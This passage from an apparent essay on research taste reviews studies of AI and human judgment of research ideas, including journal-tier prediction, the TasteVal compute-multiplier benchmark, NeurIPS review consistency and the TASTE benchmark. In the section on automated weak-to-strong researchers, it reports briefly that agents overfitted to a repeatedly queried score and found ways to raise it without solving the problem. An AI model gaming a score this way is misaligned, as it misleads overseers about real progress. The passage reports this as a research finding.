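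In every field, the best model beat the 25% expected from guessing, with scores ranging from 55.0% in public administration to 85.5% in psychology. In management, Gong and colleagues also recruited two panels of people to take the same test of 120 pitches, one of 48 journal editors and editorial board members and the other of 174 junior researchers.

| Judge of management pitches | Correct tier |
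|---|---|
| Best fine-tuned model (Qwen3-4B) | 59.2% |
| Majority vote of the editors, leaving out ties | 41.6% |
| Majority vote of the junior researchers, leaving out ties | 40.8% |
| Average individual editor | 36.2% |
| Average of 11 frontier models, without fine-tuning | 31.1% |
| Guessing | 25% |

The editors barely agreed with one another, scoring 0.047 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They scored 0.307 on a measure that counts near misses as partial agreement, so they had some shared sense of which pitches were better but drew the lines between tiers in different places. Their majority vote is also weak evidence of a joint verdict, because each pitch had only about three editors' ratings and 31 of the 120 ended in ties. More ratings might not have helped much, since the junior researchers supplied about 21 per pitch and did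 no better.

Gong and colleagues conclude that journals preserve a judgment that no individual editor can state or apply alone, and describe it as Collins's collective tacit knowledge in a form that a computer can use. This would contradict the claim that taste passes only through shared work. But the models were trained on thousands of answers to the exact question used in the test, while the people had studied none. The answer key was also the journal's decision, so an editor who thought a top journal had published a weak idea would lose marks for saying so.

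Much of the fine-tuned models' advantage seems to have come from knowing where the lines between tiers fall. When asked to name a pitch's tier, six of the 11 frontier models never answered "limited", and Claude Opus 4.6 put 87% of the pitches in one tier. When Gong and colleagues instead showed models two pitches and asked which was better, GPT-5.2 was right 78.7% of the time and GPT-4.1 was right 76.0% of the time. Fine-tuning raised GPT-4.1's score to 84.3%, even though the model had not trained on this kind of question. But general-purpose models were already fairly good at telling which of two ideas a better journal had published, and they did poorly mainly when they had to name the tier.

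The fine-tuned models' confidence also helped predict their accuracy, whereas the editors' confidence had no reliable connection with theirs. In all eight fields, the models were more confident in their correct answers than in their wrong ones, and the 10% of answers in which they were most confident were 94.6% correct on average. The models' confidence can therefore help users decide when to consult a person, as Gong and colleagues recommend.

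Gong and colleagues also trained models on the management data by reinforcement learning, rewarding them for reasoning in writing before they named a tier. These models reached 40.3%, well below the 55.0% to 59.2% from plain fine-tuning. Gong and colleagues suggest that this kind of judgment is learned more reliably from examples than from stated reasons. If so, Polanyi was right that experts can't fully explain their judgment, but a learner may not need the explanation. The result comes from one field and one training set-up, however, and Tong and colleagues got large gains from reinforcement learning with written reasoning. The difference may come from the task, since Tong's models chose between two papers, which doesn't require knowing where four tiers begin and end.

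The models' knowledge also goes out of date, as Collins and Thorne would expect of taste learned from text. A model that Gong and colleagues trained on management articles from 2015 to 2020 scored 46.7% on the recent pitches, compared with 58.3% for the same kind of model trained on newer articles. The older model called about 50% more pitches exceptional than it should have, apparently because standards had risen. It still did better than the editors.

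### Fashion, prestige and appearance

A paper's citation count depends on much more than the quality of its idea. A famous author or university attracts readers, and a fashionable topic has more researchers who might cite the paper. *SciImpact* (2026), a benchmark of 215,928 paper pairs, goes beyond citations because they correlate with some other forms of recognition but don't capture everything that makes research influential.

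Tong and colleagues have a good answer to the objection about fame. In 541 of their pairs, both papers were linked to the same computer scientist and came from the same subfield and the same three months, so the author's reputation can't explain why one did better. Another 245 pairs matched papers on closely related topics, as measured by the similarity of their titles and abstracts, which rules out broad topic as the explanation. Training still raised the scores of both Qwen3 models on both sets, by 8.3 to 11.8 percentage points.

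The controls do less to correct for fashion. Two papers can be on nearly the same topic while only one uses this year's popular method, and a model that recognised the method would look like a good judge. Tong and colleagues accept that they can't remove every bias from citations, and that some important papers receive few citations at first. Longer citation records would help identify those papers but wouldn't remove the biases.

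Using journal rank avoids the long wait for citations, but rank is a form of prestige. Journals also have specialities, and a model could learn these instead of learning to judge ideas. For example, Gong and colleagues' lists put some tourism and hospitality journals under sociology. If such journals were mostly in one tier, a model could predict the tier of a pitch about hotel guests from its topic alone. Gong and colleagues kept these journals in the main benchmark and ran separate checks without them.

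Gong and colleagues noticed this kind of shortcut in frontier models too. When a prompt described the tiers using well-known lists of journals, the models often tried to guess the journal from the pitch's topic and style instead of evaluating the idea, and the researchers left that prompt out of their main comparison. A fine-tuned model could learn the same associations without seeing a journal's name. The researchers point out, however, that models without fine-tuning score near chance, even though their training data probably included a lot about which journals are prestigious. That isn't conclusive, because fine-tuning may teach a model which topics and styles go with which tier.

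A better test cut each pitch to two or three sentences, which removed much of the language about theory and contribution. The fine-tuned GPT-4.1 fell only from 55.0% to 49.2%, so it kept most of what it had learned. The much smaller GPT-4.1-nano fell from 57.5% to 33.3%. Its slightly higher score on the full pitches gave no sign that it depended so heavily on how authors frame their work.

Konan, Liu and Liu (2026), in *PaperScorer*, trained models to predict whether machine-learning conferences would accept a paper. To remove shortcuts, they deleted names, affiliations, acknowledgements and references, gave accepted and rejected papers the same anonymous format, and used equal numbers of each. Their best model was right 68% of the time on submissions to ICLR, compared with 50% for guessing. It reached 77% on a second collection, but they inferred most of the rejections in that collection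 from a paper's absence from the published proceedings.

Part of the shortfall comes from disagreement among reviewers. In experiments at the NeurIPS conference in 2014 and 2021, two committees judged the same papers, and each rejected about half of those the other accepted. From this, Konan and colleagues roughly estimate that even an ideal predictor would score only about 80% on a balanced set. Their model did best on papers that reviewers had rated very high or very low. Both it and the frontier models performed close to chance on papers in the middle, where a researcher most needs an experienced judge.

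The format of the input also mattered. The model did better with images of the pages than with the text alone, a model with 3 billion parameters did about as well as one with 7 billion, and shrinking the whole paper to a single image barely hurt. Much of the text must be hard to read at that size, so the model was probably relying heavily on what a good paper looks like. Figures and layout are partly a sign of careful work, as Konan and colleagues suggest, but an advisor reading a one-page proposal doesn't have those cues.

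Citations may become a worse guide as language models write more of the literature. *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* (2026) had models choose which papers to cite and compared each model's choices with what the same model would do if it had no preferences. Every model concentrated its citations on a few papers and repeatedly left others out, even after dozens of chances to cite them. Experts in the field showed no comparable effect. If models choose a growing share of citations, a judge trained on citations will increasingly learn the habits of other models.

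### Finished papers and untested ideas

The student's advisor judged three proposals before anyone had run an experiment. Scientific Judge evaluates abstracts, which usually include results. If the Portuguese experiment had found a large difference between the languages, its abstract would mention it, and most readers could then see that the project had been worth doing. Matching papers by author, date and topic doesn't help with this, because the results are still in the abstracts. The model may therefore score well by recognising success from reported results, which is easier than predicting it.

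Gong and colleagues removed the results for this reason, but their example pitches show how difficult that is. One pitch, for a study of whether listing video-game skills on a CV affects a job applicant's chances, describes the experimental design and then the study's contribution, which is to highlight a gap between the possible benefits of gaming skills and "actual hiring biases". A careful reader could guess what the study found. In another pitch, about employees who work hard for their families' sake, the contribution is to reveal the "dark side" of that motivation. Authors often decide how to describe their contribution after seeing their results, so a summary of a finished paper can give away the outcome without stating it.

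Fan and colleagues use later knowledge to train a model but withhold it when the model judges. They rewrite papers as proposals, and a student language model judges each one using only what someone could have known at the time. A teacher model, which is given later results and reactions, then identifies the causes of the student's errors and revises its scoring rules. If the student gave a high mark for novelty merely because the proposal claimed to be new, the teacher might add a rule requiring evidence. A separate check rejects any revision that reveals an outcome. This deals with leaks in the rules, but the student's pretraining data may still have included the results. Only a prospective test, in which the judgment comes before the outcome, fully rules that out.

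### A field's verdict and an advisor's taste

Even a perfect record of citations or journal decisions would teach a model only what a field tends to reward. That would still be useful. Goldberg's pooled rating beat the typical psychologist, and a student who reliably knew what her field would find important would be ahead of most students. But an average can hide disagreement. If half a field valued simple methods and half valued powerful ones, a model trained on everyone's decisions might recommend a compromise that neither half wanted.

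Fan and colleagues therefore use the field's verdict only as a starting point. Their system scores each proposal on six criteria: generality, novelty, importance, simplicity, depth and the complexity of any algorithm. It learns weights for these criteria from the field as a whole, then adjusts them to fit one researcher's choices. This is close to Goldberg's weighted sum, except that a language model supplies the scores. Changing the weights wasn't always enough, because some researchers' preferences depended on the circumstances, and the system needed extra rules to capture them. The clinicians who thought their judgment depended on patterns may have been partly right, even though a simple sum did better in their case.

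Other researchers and the advisor could easily disagree about the student's first proposal. Researchers often cite papers that compare many models side by side, so a judge trained on citations might well have recommended starting with the survey. The advisor turned it down because he thought nobody would do anything differently afterwards, and he could be right even if the survey collected hundreds of citations.

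## The view that taste comes from running experiments and seeing the results

The student could test her advisor's verdict by doing the survey anyway and seeing whether anyone used it. Some researchers think people acquire taste this way, by making a choice, seeing how it turns out, and choosing a little better next time. An advisor has done this many more times than his students, so he can tell them in a minute what would take them months to find out. If that is mainly what he provides, a learner who could run enough experiments would hardly need him.

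People who hold this view often explain it in machine learning terms. A new researcher's intuition is like an untrained network, which guesses badly until it has seen a lot of data. Her own projects supply the data slowly, as in reinforcement learning, while a mentor supplies ready-made labels. If the comparison is right, some parts of taste should develop faster than others. An experiment can show within hours or days whether its design was any good, but it may take years to find out whether a problem was worth choosing. The comparison also leads to practical advice, such as writing down a prediction before each result arrives and guessing what a mentor will say before asking. A researcher has far more ideas than she can try, so *Research Taste Exercises* suggests that she also watch what happens when other people try them.

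### When experience leads to good judgment

Many people have decades of experience and still have poor judgment. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein tried to work out when experience leads to good judgment. Kahneman was known for experiments in which expert intuition failed, and Klein for studies of fire commanders whose intuition worked. They expected to disagree, but they mostly agreed.

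They adopt the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon's account of intuition as recognition, in which something about a situation reminds the expert of a stored pattern. On this account, intuition is reliable only if the environment is regular enough for the signs an expert notices to be linked to what happens next, and if the expert has had long practice with quick, clear feedback.

Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions. Kahneman and Klein describe nurses who could tell that infants were developing dangerous infections before blood tests came back positive, but who at first couldn't explain how. Interviewers asked them about specific incidents and identified the signs they were using, some of which were not yet in the medical literature. They then used these signs to train new nurses. This is tacit knowledge in Polanyi's sense, but Kahneman and Klein say the nurses acquired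 it by seeing enough sick infants, without needing a master.

Stock traders get plenty of practice and feedback, but the market is too irregular for them to learn from. Environments with misleading feedback are even worse. Kahneman and Klein's example is an early twentieth-century physician who was good at predicting which patients would develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling the patients' tongues, and because he didn't wash his hands, he was giving them the disease. He must have felt very sure of himself, but Kahneman and Klein warn that confidence is a poor guide to whether an intuition is sound.

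Scientists probably have good intuition for some of their decisions and not for others. The psychologists Kahneman and Klein cite a list that includes physicists and mathematicians among the professions with genuine expertise. But they think most professionals are skilled at only some of their tasks and have trouble telling which ones. A researcher who is excellent at designing experiments could easily have no special talent for choosing problems, and would feel just as confident about both.

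Feedback on problem choice can also mislead, much as the physician's did. The advisor who rejects surveys never finds out how they would have turned out. If he gives the projects he likes to his best students, those projects will tend to succeed whether or not he chose them well.

### How much feedback each learner gets

Outcomes and an advisor's verdicts are hard to compare, as an example with mostly invented numbers shows. Suppose the student completes two projects a year for five years and sees ten full outcomes. Over the same period, she brings her advisor three ideas a week, 48 weeks a year, and gets 720 verdicts. Half the ideas are good, and 70% of his verdicts are correct.

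A verdict that is right with probability p carries 1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits of information about whether an idea is good, where a perfectly clear outcome carries one bit. At p = 0.7 this is about 0.12 bits, so the 720 verdicts carry as much information as about 85 clear outcomes, far more than the ten from her own projects. If he is right only 55% of the time, they are equivalent to about five. The formula also overstates the information in his verdicts, because it treats his mistakes as random, and mistakes caused by a habitual dislike of surveys aren't random.

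In Jaffe and Sherburn's test of AI agents, the strongest models proposed about 24 experiments per attempt at a task, and a typical attempt took two days. At that rate, a hundred copies working for a month could run about 36,000 experiments. But each experiment tests something narrow, such as whether a different mix of training data improves a small model. The student's ten outcomes show whether whole projects were worth doing, and no number of narrow results can show that.

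### Measuring taste in computing time

Jaffe and Sherburn's test, TasteVal, measures what a researcher can do with narrow results of this kind. It has eight tasks in AI research, such as choosing training data or making a model resist hostile prompts. They keep the tasks secret so that models can't train on them, but they published an example that isn't in the test. In it, the researcher chooses 500 million tokens (word fragments) of web text in nine languages to train a small model. The pool contains about 1.5 billion tokens of Mandarin Chinese but only 12 million of Zulu, and the score weights every language equally. Giving each language an equal share would mean repeating the Zulu text more than four times. Nobody can look up whether that works better than giving Zulu a smaller share, and trying it uses part of the budget.

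The model under test only designs experiments and interprets the results. To keep programming skill from affecting the comparison, a fixed second model, Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs each experiment and reports what happened without suggesting what to do next. Each attempt is allowed 40 hours of computing on one high-end GPU and up to 120 hours overall.

Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. The experts and the AI models being tested directed the same coding model under the same limits, and the coding model had no information about whether a person or a model was directing it. The experts had between 4 and 16 paid hours to read the relevant literature beforehand, but could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best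 attempt became the standard. Each model's result is an average of six attempts per task, so a model beats the standard only if its average is better than the best human attempt.

The main measure is the compute multiplier, which for a single attempt is

M = Cₑ(s) / Cₘ(s)

where Cₑ(s) and Cₘ(s) are the computing hours that the expert and the model needed to reach score s. Because two attempts rarely end level, s is the final score of whichever did worse. If the expert finished at a certain score after all 40 hours and the model passed it after 20, M is 40/20 = 2. If the model did worse, and the expert had passed the model's final score after 10 hours, M is 10/40 = 0.25. Jaffe and Sherburn combine attempts and tasks with a geometric mean, so that being four times as fast on one task and four times as slow on another averages out to 1.

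A direct comparison with the experts breaks down for models far above or below their level. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore compare the oldest models with GPT-4 and the newest with Claude Opus 5, then convert the results into expert units. These are some of the results:

| Researcher | Compute multiplier (95% interval) | Final score, with the expert at 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 (1.15–4.37) | 1.14 |
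| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.72 (0.75–3.70) | 1.09 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 (0.77–3.02) | 1.13 |
| Best human attempt | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 (0.45–1.78) | 1.01 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.28 (0.16–0.54) | 0.70 |
| GPT-5 | 0.12 (0.06–0.21) | 0.53 |
| GPT-4 | 0.03 (0.01–0.08) | 0.22 |

Opus 5.5, the best of the 20 models, needed less than half the expert's computing time. It refused one of the eight tasks, but scoring everyone on the other seven barely changes its result. An attempt cost $282 on average for Opus 5.5 and $9,123 for an expert. The compute multiplier of the leading models has doubled every 3.0 months since December 2025 (95% interval 1.7 to 5.0), compared with every 14 months before that. The intervals for individual models are wide because results vary greatly between tasks, and Jaffe and Sherburn trust the trend more than any one model's figure.

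### Faster, but not much better

Final scores have improved much more steadily. Jaffe and Sherburn set the naive starting solution at 0 and the expert's final result at 1. On that scale, the leading models' scores have doubled about every 14.6 months since 2023, with no clear acceleration.

Both trends can be true because progress on a task usually slows down. Suppose an expert reaches 95% of her final score in 20 hours and needs another 20 for the rest. A model that finishes at 95% gets a multiplier of 0.5, while a model that reaches her full score in 20 hours gets 2. A small difference in quality therefore becomes a fourfold difference in computing time. The fast trend matters to a laboratory that is short of chips, but the slow one matters more to a laboratory that wants better solutions.

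Always knowing their score on a practice set also helped the models. On four of the tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn removed this score and told the models only that a hidden score existed. Opus 5's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With so few tasks, neither drop is statistically significant, and the experts still had their scores, which put the models at a disadvantage in the comparison. Both models made their own tests in almost every attempt. Opus 5 often looked for public data resembling what it guessed the hidden test contained. Opus 4.5 mostly set aside some of its training data, but results on that data often predicted the real score poorly. Working out how to tell whether you are making progress is a large part of research taste, and the newer model seemed better at it here.

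The experts were still better than Fable 5.1 at judging whether a result was real. In the transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the people who made the strongest attempts first measured how much the score changed between identical runs, and later ignored any one-off improvement smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. It had the same weakness as the student who wanted to write up a two-point difference before seeing a second run.

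Jaffe and Sherburn had Fable 5 search the literature and classify 540 final submissions from the models by whether they tuned a known method, combined known parts, modified a part or contained a new one. None contained a new part, and neither did any of about 1,600 other experiments from the most successful attempts. But when they classified the experts' submissions the same way, 20% tuned a known method, 72% combined known parts, 8% modified a part and none contained a new one. Forty hours on one chip may therefore be a poor setting for invention.

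### Predicting what an experiment will show

A researcher who can predict a result doesn't need to spend computing time on it. Kanke similarly argues that an agent that proposes experiments with predictable outcomes wastes a limited budget, even if it runs them all correctly.

Jaffe and Sherburn tested prediction separately, using 1,173 experiments from four of their tasks. Each model read the description of an experiment and the earlier experiments from the same attempt with their scores, then predicted its score. They divided each error by the typical change between earlier scores, so if scores had been moving by two points at a time, a prediction that was one point off had an error of 0.5. Always predicting that the score would stay the same gave an average error of 0.608. They also repeated 24 experiments nine times each and estimated from the variation in scores that even a perfect predictor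 would have an error of at least 0.211.

Models have closed about half the gap between these two figures. The error has fallen by only about 0.05 a year, so the best models still often need to run an experiment to learn its result. If the trend continues, models will have closed 90% of the gap by late 2030.

Thinking for longer between experiments may help too. When Jaffe and Sherburn made Opus 5 keep working while it waited for results, it began writing down numerical predictions and deciding in advance what would make it stop an experiment. Experienced researchers recommend both habits to students. Its efficiency rose by a factor of 1.38, but the interval (0.86 to 2.18) includes 1, so there may have been no real improvement.

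### Automated researchers at Anthropic

Wen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave AI agents a problem from AI safety research. People may one day have to supervise models more capable than themselves, and researchers study a small version of this by training a strong model on the judgments of a weaker one. They measure success by the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

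PGR = (trained model − weak teacher) / (strong model's ceiling − weak teacher)

The ceiling is the accuracy the strong model reaches when it trains on correct answers. Suppose the weak teacher is right 60% of the time, the ceiling is 80%, and a new method reaches 75%. The method has recovered 15 of the 20 percentage points between the teacher and the ceiling, so its performance gap recovered (PGR) is 0.75.

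Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods on a task about which of two chatbot replies people prefer. Their best PGR was 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the same task, sharing their findings on a forum, and reached 0.97 within five days. This took 800 hours of agent time and cost about $18,000. The comparison was uneven because the agents worked many more hours and could invent methods, while the researchers were tuning existing ones. Still, some of the agents' successes came from directions the researchers had expected to fail, and in those cases the experiments were a better guide than the researchers' taste.

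The human contribution was a rough direction for each agent. When Wen and colleagues gave every agent a different one, the group improved faster and ended with a higher PGR than a group without directions, whose members soon settled on the same few approaches. More detailed guidance, such as a fixed sequence of steps or a list of specific ideas prepared in advance, made results worse, partly because many ideas that sounded principled didn't work. This suggests that an advisor can help such agents by giving them different starting directions and then mostly leaving them alone.

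Wen and colleagues wonder whether this requires taste. They suggest that if taste means only picking directions that turn out well, trying a diverse set of directions might replace it. That works when an attempt costs $22 an hour and a computer can score it, but the student has one career and can't try all three proposals at once.

The high score also overstates what the agents discovered. They could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, so they were partly fitting their methods to the test. They also found ways to raise the score without solving the problem, and the researchers had predicted none of them. The best method also worked on tasks in mathematics and programming, but another worked only in mathematics. Wen and colleagues tried a third on one of Anthropic's production models, where it improved the result by half a point, within the noise. The researchers suspect they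 hadn't adapted it well enough.

### Training a model on outcomes

In both studies, the agents used results to choose their next experiment, but their weights never changed. Newer models scored better, but this may only reflect greater general ability. Testing the view directly requires training a model on how its ideas turn out.

In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a system that turns a model's written ideas into code and runs them. They tested it on two problems, training a language model from scratch and improving an existing one. They then used reinforcement learning to reward the model for ideas that worked. The average idea got better, but the best ideas didn't. The model had come to propose mostly simple ideas.

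The scoring rule may explain this. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), which describes the set-up in more detail, says that an idea for improving an existing model was scored by that model's accuracy, and an idea that failed to run scored 0. Suppose a safe idea always scores 0.5, while a bold one scores 0.7 when it works but fails to run half the time. The bold idea averages only 0.35, so training makes it less likely, even though it can reach the higher accuracy. The model did learn from outcomes, but it learned to avoid failure. It might have learned something different if only the best idea in each batch had been rewarded.

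These experiments are evidence against the simplest version of the view, that a learner only needs enough results. The learner also needs a good way to judge what each result is worth, and in these experiments people had chosen that method.

Agents can also keep their experience in writing. *Experimental Experience Modeling for Autonomous Research* (2026) describes a system that turns records of past experiments into a library of reusable lessons. When an agent considers a new direction, the system looks up relevant lessons and judges whether they are enough to decide if the direction deserves more work. The system adds any new results to the library, which keeps it current, unlike a fixed collection of papers. Using the system improved the agents' research on several benchmarks.

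### Is improving a score the same as having taste?

A sceptic could accept all these results but argue that the agents were only optimising. On this view, somebody else had decided that the problem mattered and how to measure success, and those decisions required most of the taste. Jaffe and Sherburn partly agree. They describe the models' progress so far as shallow or moderate optimisation, and their test leaves out the choice of problem.

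The objection goes too far if it means that working towards a score takes no taste. A researcher with time for only about two dozen experiments has to judge which are worth trying. Older models such as OpenAI's o1 often found one solution and then adjusted its settings, as the word "optimising" suggests, and o1's multiplier was 0.07. The experts were also working towards a score, and their taste surely played a part in how they did it.

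The essay *Reinforcement Learning, Agency and Taste* makes a more interesting version of the objection, arguing that feedback improves only the abilities a learner used to get the result. A child who chooses, designs and carries out her own science project learns something about what to work on next, while a child who is given a ready-made project learns only to carry it out. The essay compares this with an experiment on two kittens that saw the same surroundings, one while walking and the other while riding in a gondola. Only the kitten that walked learned to coordinate its movements with what it saw.

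Results from kittens are weak evidence about research, but the argument fits the pattern in TasteVal. Models that design experiments for a given problem could get better at designing experiments without getting better at choosing problems. Letting them choose their own problems would fix this only if they received useful feedback, and Kahneman and Klein's conditions are hard to meet for problem choice. It takes years to see whether a choice was good, a good choice can fail through bad luck, and in a field such as political science there may be no score.

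### If no advisor is needed

A model that learns to design experiments by running them has acquired some taste without an advisor transmitting it. The value of an advisor's comments on experimental design would then have to be weighed against that of running more experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn's average Opus 5.5 attempt cost less than hiring one of their experts for two and a half hours.

An advisor's guidance would be more useful where experiments are slow or expensive. A laboratory can't train a very large model dozens of times to find the best design, and a medical researcher can't repeat a five-year trial whenever a result looks odd. In these cases, researchers have to judge from much less evidence, and an advisor who has seen a few such projects through may know things that no quick experiment would reveal.

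He would also have to decide what counts as a good outcome. Running all three of the student's proposals would show how each turned out, but she and her advisor could still disagree about which project had been worth doing.

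## The view that researchers share too little taste for it to be passed on

If the student took the same three proposals to a second advisor, he might tell her to start with the survey, and a third might prefer the doubt training. All three advisors could have long experience and good publication records, so she would have no obvious way to decide whose judgment to learn.

On the sceptical view, researchers disagree so often about what makes research good that "research taste" is just a name for personal preferences or the habits of a particular laboratory. An advisor can still pass on his preferences, but then the student has only come to like what he likes. Transmitting taste requires her judgments to improve, and if experts have no common standard, it is unclear what improvement would mean.

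The evidence for this view is that independent experts often disagree about the same work. In Gong and colleagues' study, the journal editors barely agreed with one another, and in Fan and colleagues' study, some of the quantum researchers had opposite preferences.

### Two committees, the same papers

The largest tests are the two NeurIPS experiments that Konan and colleagues used to estimate how well any predictor could do. In *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, Cortes and Lawrence (2021) revisit the 2014 experiment, which they ran as the conference's chairs. They sent about a tenth of the submissions to two separate committees, and 166 papers completed the process. The committees agreed to accept 22 and reject 101, but split on the other 43. The disagreement surprised many researchers but not the chairs. Cortes had predicted a split on 25% of the papers, and Lawrence on 20%.

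Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers and reported the results in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023). The committees disagreed on 23% of the papers, compared with the 35% expected if both had accepted the same share at random. Each committee still rejected about half of the papers the other accepted. The conference rejects about three-quarters of submissions, so most of the 77% they agreed on were papers both committees rejected.

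The committees agreed least about which papers were best. One chose 29 papers to highlight with talks and the other chose 25, but only three were on both lists. For 24 papers, each committee was unanimous and the two reached opposite decisions, so an author who heard from only one committee would have seen no sign of disagreement.

Some of the splits were close calls. When Beygelzimer and colleagues stopped counting cases where a committee had noted that its decision could go the other way, the share of split decisions fell from 23% to 16%.

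They also surveyed authors who had submitted several papers together. When co-authors ranked their joint papers by scientific contribution, they disagreed about which of two papers contributed more about a third of the time. This is some evidence against the idea that researchers pass on taste by working together. But two papers by the same team may be similar in quality, which would make them hard to rank.

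### How much of a score is personal

Cortes and Lawrence used about 6,000 review scores to estimate how much reviewers had in common. They split the score that reviewer j gave paper i into three parts:

yᵢⱼ = fᵢ + bⱼ + εᵢⱼ

Here fᵢ is the part of paper i's score that its reviewers share, bⱼ is how generous reviewer j is in general, and εᵢⱼ is reviewer j's particular opinion of paper i. The variances of the three parts were 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27. After correcting for generosity, about half of the variation in scores came from opinions that the other reviewers didn't share.

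This model probably overstates how much the two committees had in common. If each committee averaged the scores of three independent reviewers, personal opinions would partly cancel out, and the committees' averages should have a correlation of 1.28/(1.28 + 1.27/3), or about 0.75. The actual correlation was 0.55. Cortes and Lawrence consider this consistent with their model, but they compare it with the model's figure for single reviewers, 0.50. Reviewers of the same paper may have influenced one another, which could explain the gap. In that case, some of the agreement that appears to reflect a shared standard would exist only within each committee.

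The 2021 experiment gives this explanation some support, because the discussions hardly brought the two committees closer together. The correlation between the committees' average scores was 0.575 when reviewers first submitted them and 0.586 at the end, after reviewers had read the authors' replies and talked.

Cortes and Lawrence also checked the papers' citations seven years later. Among the 414 accepted papers they found, review scores had no significant correlation with citations. Among 680 rejected papers they traced to later publication, higher scores were associated with more citations. They conclude that the reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones. Part of the contrast may be statistical, because accepted papers all had fairly high scores and a narrow range makes any correlation harder to detect. Even so, the sceptical view looks stronger for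 excellent work than for weak work. An advisor who mostly tells students what to avoid may be passing on judgments that many other experts share.

### Ten researchers and 135 proposals

Conference reviewers judge finished papers, while an advisor often has only a page describing what a student hopes to do. Baig, Joren and Benton's TASTE benchmark is closer to the advisor's task. They started with 93 proposals that researchers had written for Anthropic's Fellows Program, which funds four-month projects in AI safety. Claude Opus 4.6 worked out questions that might have motivated these proposals and wrote new proposals to address them. After several rounds of selection, Baig and colleagues had 135 proposals, three for each of 45 questions.

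Baig and colleagues recruited ten AI safety researchers with between six months and four years of experience, and assigned four to each question. The researchers first worked alone, scoring each proposal from 1 (a typical idea from a language model) to 5 (one worthy of a full-time researcher) and recording how confident they were. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues compared each researcher's preferences with those of the two researchers in the other pair, who had not heard that researcher's discussion.

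| Researcher's confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All verdicts | 53% | 49% |

Two researchers choosing at random would agree half the time, so the initial 53% agreement is very close to chance. Baig and colleagues emphasise the rise from 53% to 68%, but this compares all verdicts before discussion with only the most confident ones afterwards. Across all verdicts, agreement fell slightly. Among strongly confident verdicts, it rose by nine points, but with only 76 comparisons before discussion and 65 after, that rise could easily be due to chance.

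For the final benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept strongly confident verdicts in which the researcher's scores for the two proposals differed by at least two points. They also limited each proposal to ten pairs, which left 92 pairs. Most pairs combined proposals written for different questions, and often no researcher outside the original discussion had scored both. Baig and colleagues therefore drew one outside researcher's score for each proposal and checked which was higher. This gave the 77% estimate of agreement. For the 50 pairs where a single outside researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%.

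The estimate depends heavily on a few proposals and people. Four proposals appear ten times each, and without them agreement falls to about 70%. One researcher gave 38 of the 92 verdicts. When this researcher judged proposals for the same question and was strongly confident after discussion, the others agreed only 62% of the time.

Baig and colleagues found agreement by discarding most of the disagreement, and a sceptic could object to that. But if researchers' preferences were purely personal, not much agreement would have remained, because one researcher's strong preference would not help predict another's choice, however carefully anyone selected the cases.

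### Why the researchers disagreed

Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions and had Claude Fable 5 sort 129 disagreements by their main cause.

| Main cause | Share of disagreements |
|---|---|
| Different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would generalise | 23% |
| Different weights on importance, practicality and novelty | 21% |
| One researcher had misread the proposal | 17% |
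| One researcher didn't know about relevant earlier work | 9% |
| Both found the text confusing | 6% |
| It was unclear how closely a proposal had to answer the question | 5% |
| Other causes | 19% |

About a third of these disagreements came from misreading, confusing text or not knowing the literature. They are weak evidence about taste, because more time or clearer writing could have prevented many of them. The disagreements about facts do involve taste, but they also give the sceptical view little support. If two researchers disagree about whether a technique will generalise, one of them is closer to the truth, and an advisor who has seen the technique fail can tell a student.

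The sceptical view best fits the 21% of disagreements that came from weighing criteria differently. One researcher liked a proposal to check whether jailbreaks (ways of getting round a model's safeguards) leave detectable traces. She thought it was a simple and necessary first step, while her partner thought it lacked novelty. They discussed it and understood each other's reasons, but both kept their original rankings, and neither could point to a mistake the other had made.

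### What agreement says about accuracy

Agreement of 53% sounds as though the researchers knew almost nothing, but it can hide a fair amount of skill. Suppose that one proposal in each pair really is better, and that two researchers independently pick it with the same probability p. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their rate of agreement is

a = p² + (1 − p)²

Solving for p, and assuming the researchers do at least as well as chance, gives

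p = ½(1 + √(2a − 1))

Agreement of 53% therefore implies that each researcher is right about 62% of the time, agreement of 68% implies 80%, and the final benchmark's 77% implies about 87%.

These figures also limit what a learner can score. If a researcher's verdicts are right 80% of the time, a learner who always picked the better proposal would match only 80% of them. If the verdicts are right 62% of the time, the same learner would score 62%. A low score may therefore reflect errors in the researcher's verdicts as well as the learner's poor judgment.

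But the limit applies to the score, not to how good the learner's judgment can become. If 25 independent researchers were each right 62% of the time, their majority vote would be right about 89% of the time. A learner with access to many researchers' verdicts could in principle judge better than any one of them.

The calculation depends on several doubtful assumptions. When agreement is near 50%, a small error in measuring it greatly changes p. The 53% comes from 370 comparisons, so it is uncertain by at least five points either way. Agreement of 50% would imply no skill, while 58% would imply that each researcher is right 70% of the time.

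Some pairs are also easier than others. Suppose everyone judges 36% of pairs correctly and guesses on the rest. Agreement is again 68%, but each researcher is right only 68% of the time. If difficulty varies and researchers never do worse than chance, their accuracy is between 68% and the formula's 80%.

The weakest assumption may be that researchers make mistakes independently. Those who trained in the same places may make the same mistakes, which raises their agreement without making them more accurate. In an example from Cortes and Lawrence, two committees that both choose papers by the number of references would agree perfectly and still have terrible taste.

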